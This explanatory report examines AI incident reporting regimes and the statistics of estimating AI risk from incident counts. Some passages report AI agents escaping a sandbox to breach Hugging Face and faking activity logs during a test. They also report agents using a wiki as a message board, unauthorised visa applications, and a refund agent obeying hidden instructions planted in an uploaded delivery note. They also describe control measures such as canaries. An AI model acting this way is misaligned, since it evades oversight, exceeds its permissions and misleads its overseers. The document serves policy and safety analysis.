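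EU law defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment but kept the separate duty for general-purpose models in place.

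Probably none of these laws would have required the furniture retailer to report its weekend of wrong refunds as an AI incident. It does not train frontier models, and the EU does not normally treat a refund agent as high-risk. If it used AI to rank job applicants in the EU, then from December 2027 it would have to report serious incidents as a deployer, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the national authority. Hennis points out that this order makes sense because the provider can investigate the system.

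### The Hugging Face breach under these laws

California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it did not require a report of the breach. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

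The breach fell outside the law for two reasons. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local adds that the law can also cover dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. The agents did fake parts of their activity logs, but they did so during a test.

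Legislators had considered a broader rule, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, a change to the bill limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. He was defending his own bill and running for Congress when he said this. OpenAI's leaders opposed the earlier bill but have since called for the current law to be stronger.

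New York's shorter deadline would probably have made no difference. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the final version adopted some of California's key definitions. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI also announced the breach one day after discovering it, sooner than either state's ordinary deadline required.

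On 23 July the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had informed it of the breach, and it described their collaboration as good but gave no details, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began ten days later. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the breach.

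The notice led to contacts between OpenAI and the Commission, but it did not trigger an independent investigation or oblige OpenAI to share lessons with other developers, because the EU's rules require neither. By mid-October, the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, explains that the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The notice may not have prompted these requests, since the Commission had already sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September.

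Two other cases suggest that OpenAI was unsure where the EU's threshold lies. Between May and July, thousands of its agents used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a message board. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* confirms that OpenAI filed an incident report, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required one. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The number of reports the AI Office receives will therefore depend partly on how cautiously each company reads the definition.

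### How compulsory reports can create another silo

If one failure of an AI model seriously injured people in California, New York and Germany, the developer might have to report it to three authorities, each with its own deadline. From December 2027, a provider of high-risk systems might also have to report to several national authorities within the EU. Each authority would hold a record that outsiders could not see.

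The records may also lack the details other companies need. California's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law does not require the form to cover the model's version, its permissions or the controls that failed, which are some of the details Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have. A state official could therefore know that an incident happened without knowing which precaution would have prevented it.

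Developers and members of the public can submit confidential reports through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may share them with its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security. The law doesn't list other AI developers as recipients, so it provides no direct way to warn them.

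California and New York each plan to publish a yearly summary. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed and send it to the legislature and the governor. New York's office will include observations about model safety and suggested changes to the law in its summary, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. As of early December 2026, neither summary was due or had been published.

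The two summaries may be hard to combine because anonymised totals would not show which incidents appear in both. Suppose California counts four incidents in a year and New York counts three. The combined total could be anywhere from four, if California's count includes all of New York's incidents, to seven, if none overlap. Illinois will add another set of rules at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes them as similar to California's and New York's but with independent audits.

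California's first summary may contain few incidents or none. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. She also said no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. An empty summary could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to report, or that the definition excluded what did happen.

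A future federal rule might reduce duplicate reporting but leave California with less information. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and developers may then follow that instead. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so incidents that companies reported only to the federal government could be missing from the state's summary unless federal officials passed the reports on.

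The deadlines also do little to speed up discovery, because California's and the EU's start only when the company knows of an incident. Neither would have started during the weeks before Anthropic found its earliest break-in. New York's can start earlier, when a developer learns facts that give it reasonable grounds to believe an incident occurred, but a developer that never searches its transcripts might not learn those facts.

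### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, proposes seven changes to state and EU rules. The Hugging Face case shows what most of them could do.

1. Make developers report near misses. OpenAI might then have had to report the warning sign its staff saw on 26 May.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This would remove one of the two reasons California's law did not apply.
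3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The outside investigators of the breach worked within limits that OpenAI set.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent acted. Hugging Face could not tell this from its log.
5. Specify the data developers must preserve. Ezell and colleagues observed in 2025 that a draft of the EU's code of practice called for an analysis of root causes, but that the EU had not explained what information it should rest on.
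6. Test safe harbour arrangements that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The first two changes need to be made together. If California covered evaluations but still limited reporting to incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, the law would probably still not cover the Hugging Face breach. The seventh change would do the most to make reports available outside the regulator, because the first six could all produce better reports that stay in its files.

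Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from sharing data on failures. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could learn from a candid report when a company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew. A safe harbour would address this fear by protecting companies that meet set conditions from certain legal consequences.

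California's law leaves much of this problem unsolved. It keeps incident reports out of public records, but that does not stop the government from using a report against the company that wrote it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and is among the officials who may pass incident reports to other parts of government.

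IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith, which would give them a financial reason to keep reporting after they join.

A badly designed safe harbour could protect a careless company, such as one that ignored several alerts, reported quickly once the damage was done and then claimed immunity. One solution would be to stop opponents from using the report itself in court but keep the company liable for anything they can prove from other evidence. Victims might still object, because the report could contain the only evidence of what the company knew.

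### The case against broad duties

Near misses are useful evidence because they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. Wei and Heim include them in their definition of an incident, and Hoefer argues that they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows only what failed once. But a legal duty to report them has drawbacks, and some of the objections are strong.

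The first problem is the number of cases. If agents took unauthorised actions as often as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise, a developer that ran 10,000 tests would have about 820 cases to assess. Tests with normal safeguards would probably produce fewer, but requiring a full report on each case could still make the few important ones hard to find.

A duty to report near misses would also be hard to apply because there is no agreed way to count repeated failures. Researchers attributed 14,666 edits on the German wiki to 3,103 agents. Those edits could count as one near miss, 3,103 or 14,666. A regulator could limit the work by asking for full reports on the most serious cases and a regular count of the rest, along with the number of tests. It would need to define the categories precisely, or developers would count differently from one another.

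Companies may also respond to a reporting duty by writing defensively, and a law can enforce a filing deadline much more easily than candor. A useful report might state that an engineer saw an alert and let the test continue. A lawyer might change this to "staff assessed the alert under existing procedures", which could be accurate, but other developers would learn nothing from it.

Reporting rules are harder to enforce for near misses than for accidents. An injured person or a hacked company may notice an accident, but an attempt that fails inside a developer's systems may leave no outside witness. The most careful developers would then report the most near misses and look the most dangerous, while a developer that didn't check for them would appear safe. Regular outside audits would help but add to the cost.

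The Frontier Model Forum, through which the largest developers exchange information, emphasises a narrower aim. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". The Forum's members have an interest in avoiding broad reporting duties, but it is reasonable to care about who receives reports, because a report that goes only to a state emergency office does little to help another developer whose agents are about to make the same mistake.

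For small deployers, the cost of reporting could easily exceed the benefit. In the earlier example, the furniture retailer paid a lawyer $4,000 to check one incident report. If the law required a similar report whenever its agent wrongly refunded a $60 lamp, the retailer would spend far more on reporting than it lost. It might stop using the agent or stop looking for mistakes.

Frontier developers can bear this burden more easily. New York reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer already keeps transcripts and employs security staff, and its models may affect thousands of other companies, so a duty to report near misses is much easier to justify for a few such developers than for every business with a chatbot. But reports from frontier developers alone would not give the retailer's security manager the information needed about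 ordinary refund agents.

### The federal practices of October 2026

The US federal government defines an AI incident more broadly than California does, but imposes no binding duty to report one. After Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, told developers to report incidents immediately. The task force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but did not say how it would check compliance or punish companies that failed to report, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios account.

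MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, said it would not "just sit around and wait for the companies". He suggested outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents.

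On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test advanced agents. Under their definition, a control incident need not harm anyone outside the developer. National Law Review lists several examples that need not involve hacking, including unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

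Under these definitions, the Hugging Face breach would be a control incident, and the agent that OpenAI's staff saw reaching the internet in May would be at least a near miss. The practices call for developers to share information about both kinds of event with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Developers must still meet any separate legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA.

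Much of the document covers what developers should do before they report anything. Developers should give agents only the access they need and place decoys, known as canaries, where an agent would touch them only if it had escaped. They should plan to shut agents down if monitoring fails, preserve the model and its test environment for investigators, and check that the controls work before restarting. Hoefer notes that the document also calls for logs that are hard to tamper with and an analysis of root causes. Developers that followed this advice would have better evidence to share, though they might not share all of it.

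The practices offer much less to organisations that an agent breaks into. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that there were over 80. About half reached an outside party. He argues that the practices are written for developers and neglect the accounts and credentials that a deployed agent uses, which a victim could monitor. His company sells security services, but the gap he describes is consistent with the practices' stated audience.

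NIST has since published a report on its May workshop, whose participants called for common formats for recording and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine what AI-specific reporting should include and to set up a community for sharing lessons. Common formats would make it easier to combine reports from different authorities, but only if the states and the EU also adopted them.

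On 3 December, officials met the six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. None of the dates in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* concerns reporting incidents to the government. A task force launched in October is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

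## Why counts of incidents do not give the size of a risk

Even if every regulator, sharing scheme and public database published all the reports it received, the furniture retailer's security manager would know how many AI incidents people had recorded, but not how likely each kind was to happen at her company. The number of records depends on how often AI systems fail, how many are in use, and how many of their failures people report.

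### Five factors behind one count

For incidents of one kind, the expected number of records is:

Expected records = true rate × exposure × chance of detection × chance of disclosure × chance of collection

The true rate is the number of incidents per deployment-year (one AI system in use for one year), and exposure is the number of deployment-years. The three chances are that someone notices the AI system failed, that someone reports the failure outside the company, and that the report gets into the database. They condense the six filters between an event and a public database into three steps. Each chance applies only to incidents that got through the previous step.

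In the invented example below, 1,000 shops each run one AI agent for a year. The agents sometimes pay refunds they should not, and sometimes insult customers.

| | Wrong refunds | Insults |
|---|---|---|
| True rate per deployment-year | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| True cases | 200 | 20 |
| Chance of detection | 40% | 100% |
| Chance of disclosure | 10% | 62.5% |
| Chance of collection | 50% | 80% |
| Overall chance of reaching the record | 2% | 50% |
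| Expected entries | 4 | 10 |

Wrong refunds are ten times as common as insults, but the database has two and a half times as many entries about insults. Anyone who ranked the two risks by number of entries would get the order wrong.

The count alone does not show how many cases occurred. Ten entries could come from 20 cases that each had a 50% chance of being recorded, or from 1,000 cases that each had a 1% chance. Waiting for more entries would not help, because we would expect the same number next year under either explanation.

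Disease researchers have the same problem. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, tried to estimate the true number of tuberculosis cases in each part of Brazil. They show that a high rate of disease with poor reporting fits the recorded cases as well as a low rate with good reporting. To tell which is true, researchers need either some places where every case was reported or an outside estimate of the share of cases reported. Brazil had such an estimate, which put detection at between 84% and 91% for 2012 to 2014, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI incidents.

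Another approach is to look for features that predict which cases get reported. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, tested this with simulated data. With 50 data points, they could not reliably tell whether a feature made reporting more or less likely, however strong its real effect. Adding expert knowledge about reporting improved their method. The problem is harder when one feature affects both the true number of cases and how many get reported. Company size probably affects both for AI, because a large company runs more systems and attracts more journalists.

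The manager could still work out how bad the reporting would have to be to change her ranking. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating the range of true rates that fits a given share of unreported incidents. If she knew that at least half of all cases were recorded, the ten entries for insults would mean 10 to 20 cases and the four for wrong refunds 4 to 8, so insults would be more common. If as few as 2% might be recorded, the ranges would be 10 to 500 and 4 to 200, and the order would be unknown. Leaving chance aside, the order in the record is correct unless an insult is more than 2.5 times as likely to be recorded as a wrong refund, and in the table it is 25 times as likely.

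*The Agent Incident Registry* warns against using its collection of incidents for rankings. Its counts depend on who publishes, and the largest share of records comes from a single independent research site. A malware campaign also gets one record, however many victims it has. The counts by category therefore do not show which failures are most common.

### A comparison with compulsory reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where a public database of AI incidents can be compared with a much fuller record. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, month by month from January 2019 to February 2025.

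The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, did not produce a statistically significant match. The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using each source. The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

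There is reason for caution about the exact figures, because the paper gives the length of the period as 85 months when it is 74. The two sources would also have differed somewhat even if the database had missed nothing, because it includes some crashes outside California and some cars under human supervision. A correlation this low is still good evidence that the database's monthly counts are a poor guide to collisions.

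Even a nearly complete count of crashes can mislead without the distance driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* uses national crash reports, which rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The 2025 distance is partly extrapolated from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, but the rate still fell unless the true distance was below about 108 million miles.

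Some researchers accept that incident counts don't show how many cases there are, but hope that they still show the trend. If a database always captures 2% of cases, twice as many entries means twice as many cases. The pragmatic framework relies partly on this argument, which is sound as long as the captured share stays the same.

The framework's example of cyberattacks on financial firms shows how easily that share can change. It uses two annual reports by the telecommunications company Verizon, which combine data from investigators, insurers and police forces. Between the two reports, recorded breaches at large financial firms more than halved, from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose by 40%, from 927 to 1,300. The contributors to the reports vary from year to year, and most of the breaches were at firms of unknown size. A bank's security manager could conclude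 from the same source that breaches had fallen or risen sharply.

### What it means to have no recorded incidents

Many organisations have no AI incidents on record. That is weak evidence of safety unless they have a lot of exposure and would have noticed a failure.

If incidents happen independently at a rate of r per deployment-year, the chance of seeing none in T deployment-years is e^(−rT). This chance is about 5% when r is 3/T and smaller when r is higher, so when no incidents have been seen, statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper bound on the rate.

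Suppose the retailer has run 50 AI agents for one year without an incident, which gives it 50 deployment-years. The upper bound on its incident rate is 3/50, or 6% a year. The true rate could be far lower, but a year without incidents is also consistent with a rate of three a year across the 50 agents. If 40 such firms pooled their records and none had an incident, they would have 2,000 deployment-years and an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15% a year.

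This calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **The firms detect every incident.** If they notice only one in five, the retailer's bound rises from 6% to 30%, and the pooled bound from 0.15% to 0.75%.
- **Their systems are similar.** If 39 of the 40 firms have agents that cannot pay refunds, their records contain no information about wrong refunds.
- **Incidents are independent.** A failure at one firm must not make a failure at another more likely.

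The first assumption is the hardest to check, because a record with no incidents looks the same whether nothing happened or nobody noticed. In the comparison with California's collision reports, the AI Incident Database had no new self-driving incident in 54% of months. Abraham and colleagues say that California received at least one collision report in every month, although elsewhere they give a monthly range that starts at zero. They classify months without a database entry as "absence of evidence", not evidence that nothing happened.

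Systems that look alike may also carry different risks. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' AI models. The models were similar in age and ability, but the results differed greatly, apparently because the companies had different safeguards. Two shops using the same model could also face very different risks if only one requires a person to approve refunds.

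Shared models and suppliers make the assumption of independence less reliable, because one defect can affect many companies at once. Suppose all 40 firms use the same model, and its provider updated it twelve times during the year without causing an incident. The firms then have twelve observations of the risk of a bad update, rather than 2,000 separate deployment-years. Twelve harmless updates are compatible with a chance of up to 22% that the next one causes an incident, which could affect all 40 firms on the same day.

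The pooled bound of 0.15% is therefore useful for failures that arise separately in each firm, such as a wrong setting, but much too low for failures that come from a common supplier. Ordinary software has already caused losses of this kind. Trout and colleagues cite the 2024 outage at the security company CrowdStrike, which is estimated to have cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

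### How pooled data help a single firm

Pooling also helps a firm that has had an incident. Suppose the retailer has had one incident in 10 deployment-years with refund agents. Its raw rate is 10% a year, but a single incident is compatible with true rates from about 0.3% to 56% a year.

Now suppose that similar firms have an average rate of 2% a year. The retailer can treat this as if it were earlier experience of its own, worth 2 incidents in 100 deployment-years, and add its own record:

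Estimated rate = (2 + 1) / (100 + 10) = 3/110, or about 2.7% a year

This is called a gamma-Poisson estimate. It models the number of incidents with a Poisson distribution and the uncertainty about the rate with a gamma distribution, which Brennan and colleagues describe as a popular choice. The result is a weighted average, with a weight of 100/110 on the pool's 2% and 10/110 on the retailer's 10%. The plausible range narrows to between 0.6% and 6.6%.

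The same method stops a lucky firm from concluding that it has no risk. A firm with no incidents in 10 deployment-years would have a raw rate of zero but an estimate of 2/110, or 1.8%. As a firm gains experience, its own record has more weight in the estimate. After 100 deployment-years and 10 incidents, the retailer's estimate would be 12/200, or 6%.

The retailer has to decide how much weight to give the pool. The weight of 100 deployment-years reflects how closely the retailer expects to resemble the other firms, and need not equal the amount of data they supplied. The table shows how the retailer's estimate changes with this weight if the pool's average stays at 2%.

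| How similar the firms are | What the pool is worth | Retailer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 20 incidents in 1,000 deployment-years | 2.1% |
| Fairly similar | 2 incidents in 100 deployment-years | 2.7% |
| Not very similar | 0.2 incidents in 10 deployment-years | 6.0% |

If the retailer had records from many firms, it could estimate the right weight from how much their rates vary, but with only a total it would have to guess.

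An estimate based on a pool will also be too low if the pool's members missed some of their incidents. If they had noticed only half, the pool's true average would be 4% and the retailer's estimate should be 5/110, or 4.5%. A public incident database cannot supply the starting figure, because it has no deployment-years to divide by. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* concludes that the most direct way to get them is to work with deployers and use their private audit data.

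### An index of incidents compared with usage

Without such data, researchers have tried to compare the growth of recorded incidents with the growth of AI use. The most detailed attempt is in Appendix 1 of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026). Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, but they could not calculate a rate because the available sources measure different things. Instead, they built two indices that show growth since 2023.

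They divided each data series by its 2023 value, then averaged the series in each index. Some series had no 2023 figure and entered the average later.

| Index | What it contains | Value in 2025 (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Entries on generative AI in the AI Incident Database; OpenAI's figures on content moderation and reports of child abuse material; Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and similar reports; lawsuits over generative AI | 3.77 |
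| Usage | Monthly users of Gemini; weekly users of ChatGPT; daily messages to ChatGPT; the amount of text and other data that models processed; companies' spending on access to models, counted twice | 19.26 |

Incidents roughly doubled each year, while usage more than quadrupled, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to 19.6% of its 2023 level.

To test this result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio with one series removed at a time. It fell in every version, to between 11.2% and 30.9% of its starting level by 2025. When they removed two series at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of the 36 combinations. It rose only when they removed both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which left two companies' disclosures with little data for 2023.

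These checks show that no single source produced the decline, but they cannot detect a problem that affects most of the sources, such as a fall in the share of incidents that are recorded anywhere. If that share had fallen by 80% while the true rate stayed the same, the ratio would also have fallen by 80%.

Trout and colleagues discuss this and other biases. Growing media attention adds entries to the AI Incident Database, but journalists may lose interest in failures as AI becomes routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that this loss of interest has a much stronger effect, which would make the decline look larger than it is. The companies' figures may be biased in the other direction, because they include prevented harms and rise when a company looks harder for misuse. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers' interest as well as on harm.

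The usage index also has problems. Newer models often process much more text than older ones to answer the same question, and Google runs AI on every search, even if the user didn't ask for it. Most recorded incidents involve consumers, but the spending that counts twice in the index is by companies.

The result depends heavily on which figures are compared. Entries in the AI Incident Database per dollar of company spending fell by 91%. In the only comparison that takes both figures from one company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 and its daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only 12.5%. That 12.5% fall may understate the improvement if OpenAI also got better at finding violations.

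It is well established that AI use grew faster than recorded incidents, but much less certain that each use became safer. Trout and colleagues call their conclusion "directional but not definitive". They have only three annual data points, and they note that companies have reasons to hide failures in their own operations. The index does not measure refund agents, so the retailer cannot use it to adjust its own estimate.

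### Losses dominated by rare large events

Even a perfectly accurate incident rate would leave out the size of the loss from each incident. A few records are enough to estimate the average loss if most incidents cause similar losses, but not if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events account for most of the total.

Suppose 99 out of 100 incidents cost $1,000 and the other costs $10 million. The average is about $101,000. A firm with 50 incidents on record has a 61% chance of never having had the expensive kind. If it hasn't, it would estimate the average at $1,000 and underestimate the risk about a hundredfold, even if its count of incidents were accurate.

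Trout and colleagues believe that AI losses are moving in this direction. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline little. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature, which allegedly cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also sued AI companies over deaths, and Trout and colleagues expect such cases could settle for millions or tens of millions each. The amounts claimed are not proven losses, and a few prominent lawsuits cannot establish how often large losses happen.

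Settling the question would require better cost data, which studies of public incidents rarely have. Allmendinger and colleagues, for example, had no cost data for their 1,901 incidents.

Pooling data helps less with heavy-tailed losses than with frequent small ones. Forty firms are more likely than one to have seen an expensive incident, but a single case would give them little basis for estimating how often to expect the next. Insurers also face the problem that one loss may exceed the premiums from all their other customers. Trout and colleagues warn that, in that case, selling more policies can raise the risk of a ruinous loss faster than it adds money to pay for one.

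### Data that go out of date

The calculations so far give an incident from three years ago the same weight as one from last week. This is reasonable for a machine that stays the same, but AI models, their uses and the people who attack them all change.

When a retailer lets a chatbot that could only answer questions start paying refunds, the chatbot's earlier record, however long, gives almost no evidence of how often it will make wrong payments. If 40 of the retailer's 50 deployment-years without an incident came from a chatbot that could not pay refunds, only the other 10 would count, and the upper bound on the incident rate would rise from 6% to 30%.

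Attackers can change just as quickly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that the share of malicious emails written by AI had doubled by the second half of 2024. A company that had measured before then how often such emails fooled its staff could not assume the rate still held.

Records of deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI, may contain a similar break. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents and found that recorded harm rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data. A forecast based on the five years before the break would have been too low. They adjusted for media attention and the spread of deepfake software, but they measured that spread by how many people had bookmarked eight projects on a site for programmers, which is a weak substitute for actual use. They also had no official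 record to test the result against.

Insurers normally set prices from years of past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for AI agents, because the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. They estimate that developers build, release and learn from a new generation of agents in about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars. A customer's risk could therefore change greatly before a one-year policy ends.

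Suppose incident data lose half their value every eight months. Ten years of records collected at a steady rate would then be worth only about as much as one year of fresh ones, so a single firm could never accumulate much useful evidence just by waiting.

Forty firms with 50 agents each could collect 2,000 deployment-years of data in one year, before the data had aged much. But most of these records would come from the same few models over the same few months. They would give a good estimate of how often firms misconfigured those models, but very little warning of problems with the next update.

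## What evidence would let one organisation rank its own AI risks

The furniture retailer's security manager has to choose her three defences now, with whatever evidence she can get. Other organisations in this position rely on expert lists, severity scores, threat models, tests and questionnaires. She can learn something about her risks from each of these, but none provides an incident rate.

### How organisations rank AI risks now

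The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, publishes the best-known expert ranking, a top ten of security risks for applications built on large language models. OWASP says it based the 2025 edition on brainstorming, votes and practitioners' feedback. For the 2026 edition, it also used 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms. Cyber Security News reports that 6,639 records had enough detail to classify, and that the practitioners' vote received roughly 75% of the weight.

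The vote kept prompt injection in first place, although it would not have made the list on incident numbers alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to companies' strong defences against injection, which let few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare, or if the databases filed them under their consequences, such as leaked data. Misinformation ranks only seventh, though it is one of the most common problems in the records.

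A small change in the weights can reverse a ranking that combines votes with incident records. Suppose one risk scores 100 points in the vote and 0 in the incident records, while another scores 60 and 100. The first risk leads by 75 points to 70 if the vote carries 75% of the weight, but trails by 70 to 72 if the vote carries 70%.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) describes the records as real-world incidents, but some come from vulnerability databases, which list weaknesses that attackers may never have exploited. The list is more reliable where the vote and the records agree. According to a co-founder of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, the clearest case is excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. But that ranking is for language-model applications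 in general, and a shop whose chatbot can only answer questions has little reason to rank it third.

The other common methods measure different things. The table's descriptions of tests follow Trout and colleagues.

| Method | What it measures | What an incident rate would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score | How easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage that could do, often from 0 to 10 | How often anyone exploits it |
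| Threat model | The routes by which an attacker could reach something valuable | How often attackers try each route and succeed |
| Benchmark | How an AI model scores on a standard set of tasks | How it performs inside this company's product |
| Performance evaluation | How often one system fails at the tasks it will really do | How many tasks it does and how many failures cause harm |
| Red-teaming | How badly a system behaves when skilled testers attack it | How often real attackers try, and how skilled they are |
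| Vendor questionnaire | Which precautions a supplier claims to take | Whether the answers are true and the precautions work |

Suppose testers hide instructions in 100 delivery notes and a retailer's refund agent obeys 12 of them. If equally skilled criminals upload five such notes a year, the retailer should expect 0.6 wrongful payments a year. The test measures the 12% success rate, but only logs from live systems can show how many attempts criminals make. Security teams can look up which ordinary software flaws attackers exploit, but there is no such catalogue for the tricks that work on refund agents.

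Trout and colleagues note that companies often answer insurers' questionnaires incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose, and that an annual form describes a company only at the time it is filled in.

### The minimum useful record

To estimate her own risks, the manager needs other companies' records, and each record needs at least ten fields. The table shows these fields for the weekend of wrong refunds, assuming that the delivery note caused the errors.

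| Field | Example | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| System | Refund agent on a shop's website, with the connector that reads uploads | Which of her own systems to check |
| Model version | Exact version and date of the last update | Whether to delay or reverse an update |
| Use | Handles refund requests from the public | Whether the record applies to her company |
| Permissions | Reads uploads, sees orders, pays refunds with no upper limit | Which permissions to remove or restrict |
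| Controls | Filter on uploads; no human approval | Which defence to buy |
| Cause | Hidden instructions in an upload, confirmed from logs | Whether to guard against attackers or malfunctions |
| Detection | A support clerk noticed after two days | Whether to pay for better monitoring |
| Loss | $20,400 in refunds and 60 hours of staff time | How much a defence is worth |
| Exposure | One agent for one year; 12,000 refund requests | How likely the failure is |
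| Near misses | The filter had blocked nine similar notes | Whether attackers are trying and how well the filter works |

This record contains much less than Ezell and colleagues would have companies keep for investigators. An investigator needs the text of the delivery note to establish the cause, but the manager needs only the conclusion and how certain it is. The record can therefore leave out conversations and customer data, although the combination of connector and permissions might still identify the shop.

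An incident record has to state the specific cause. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm. In one, the vehicle braked unexpectedly, and in the other it misread a stop sign. A form that recorded only a collision and an injury would make these look like the same failure, although they need different repairs.

Recording near misses lets the manager judge a defence as well as an attack. The filter stopped nine notes and missed one, so 10% got through. If the shop had recorded only the successful attack, she might conclude that the filter was useless.

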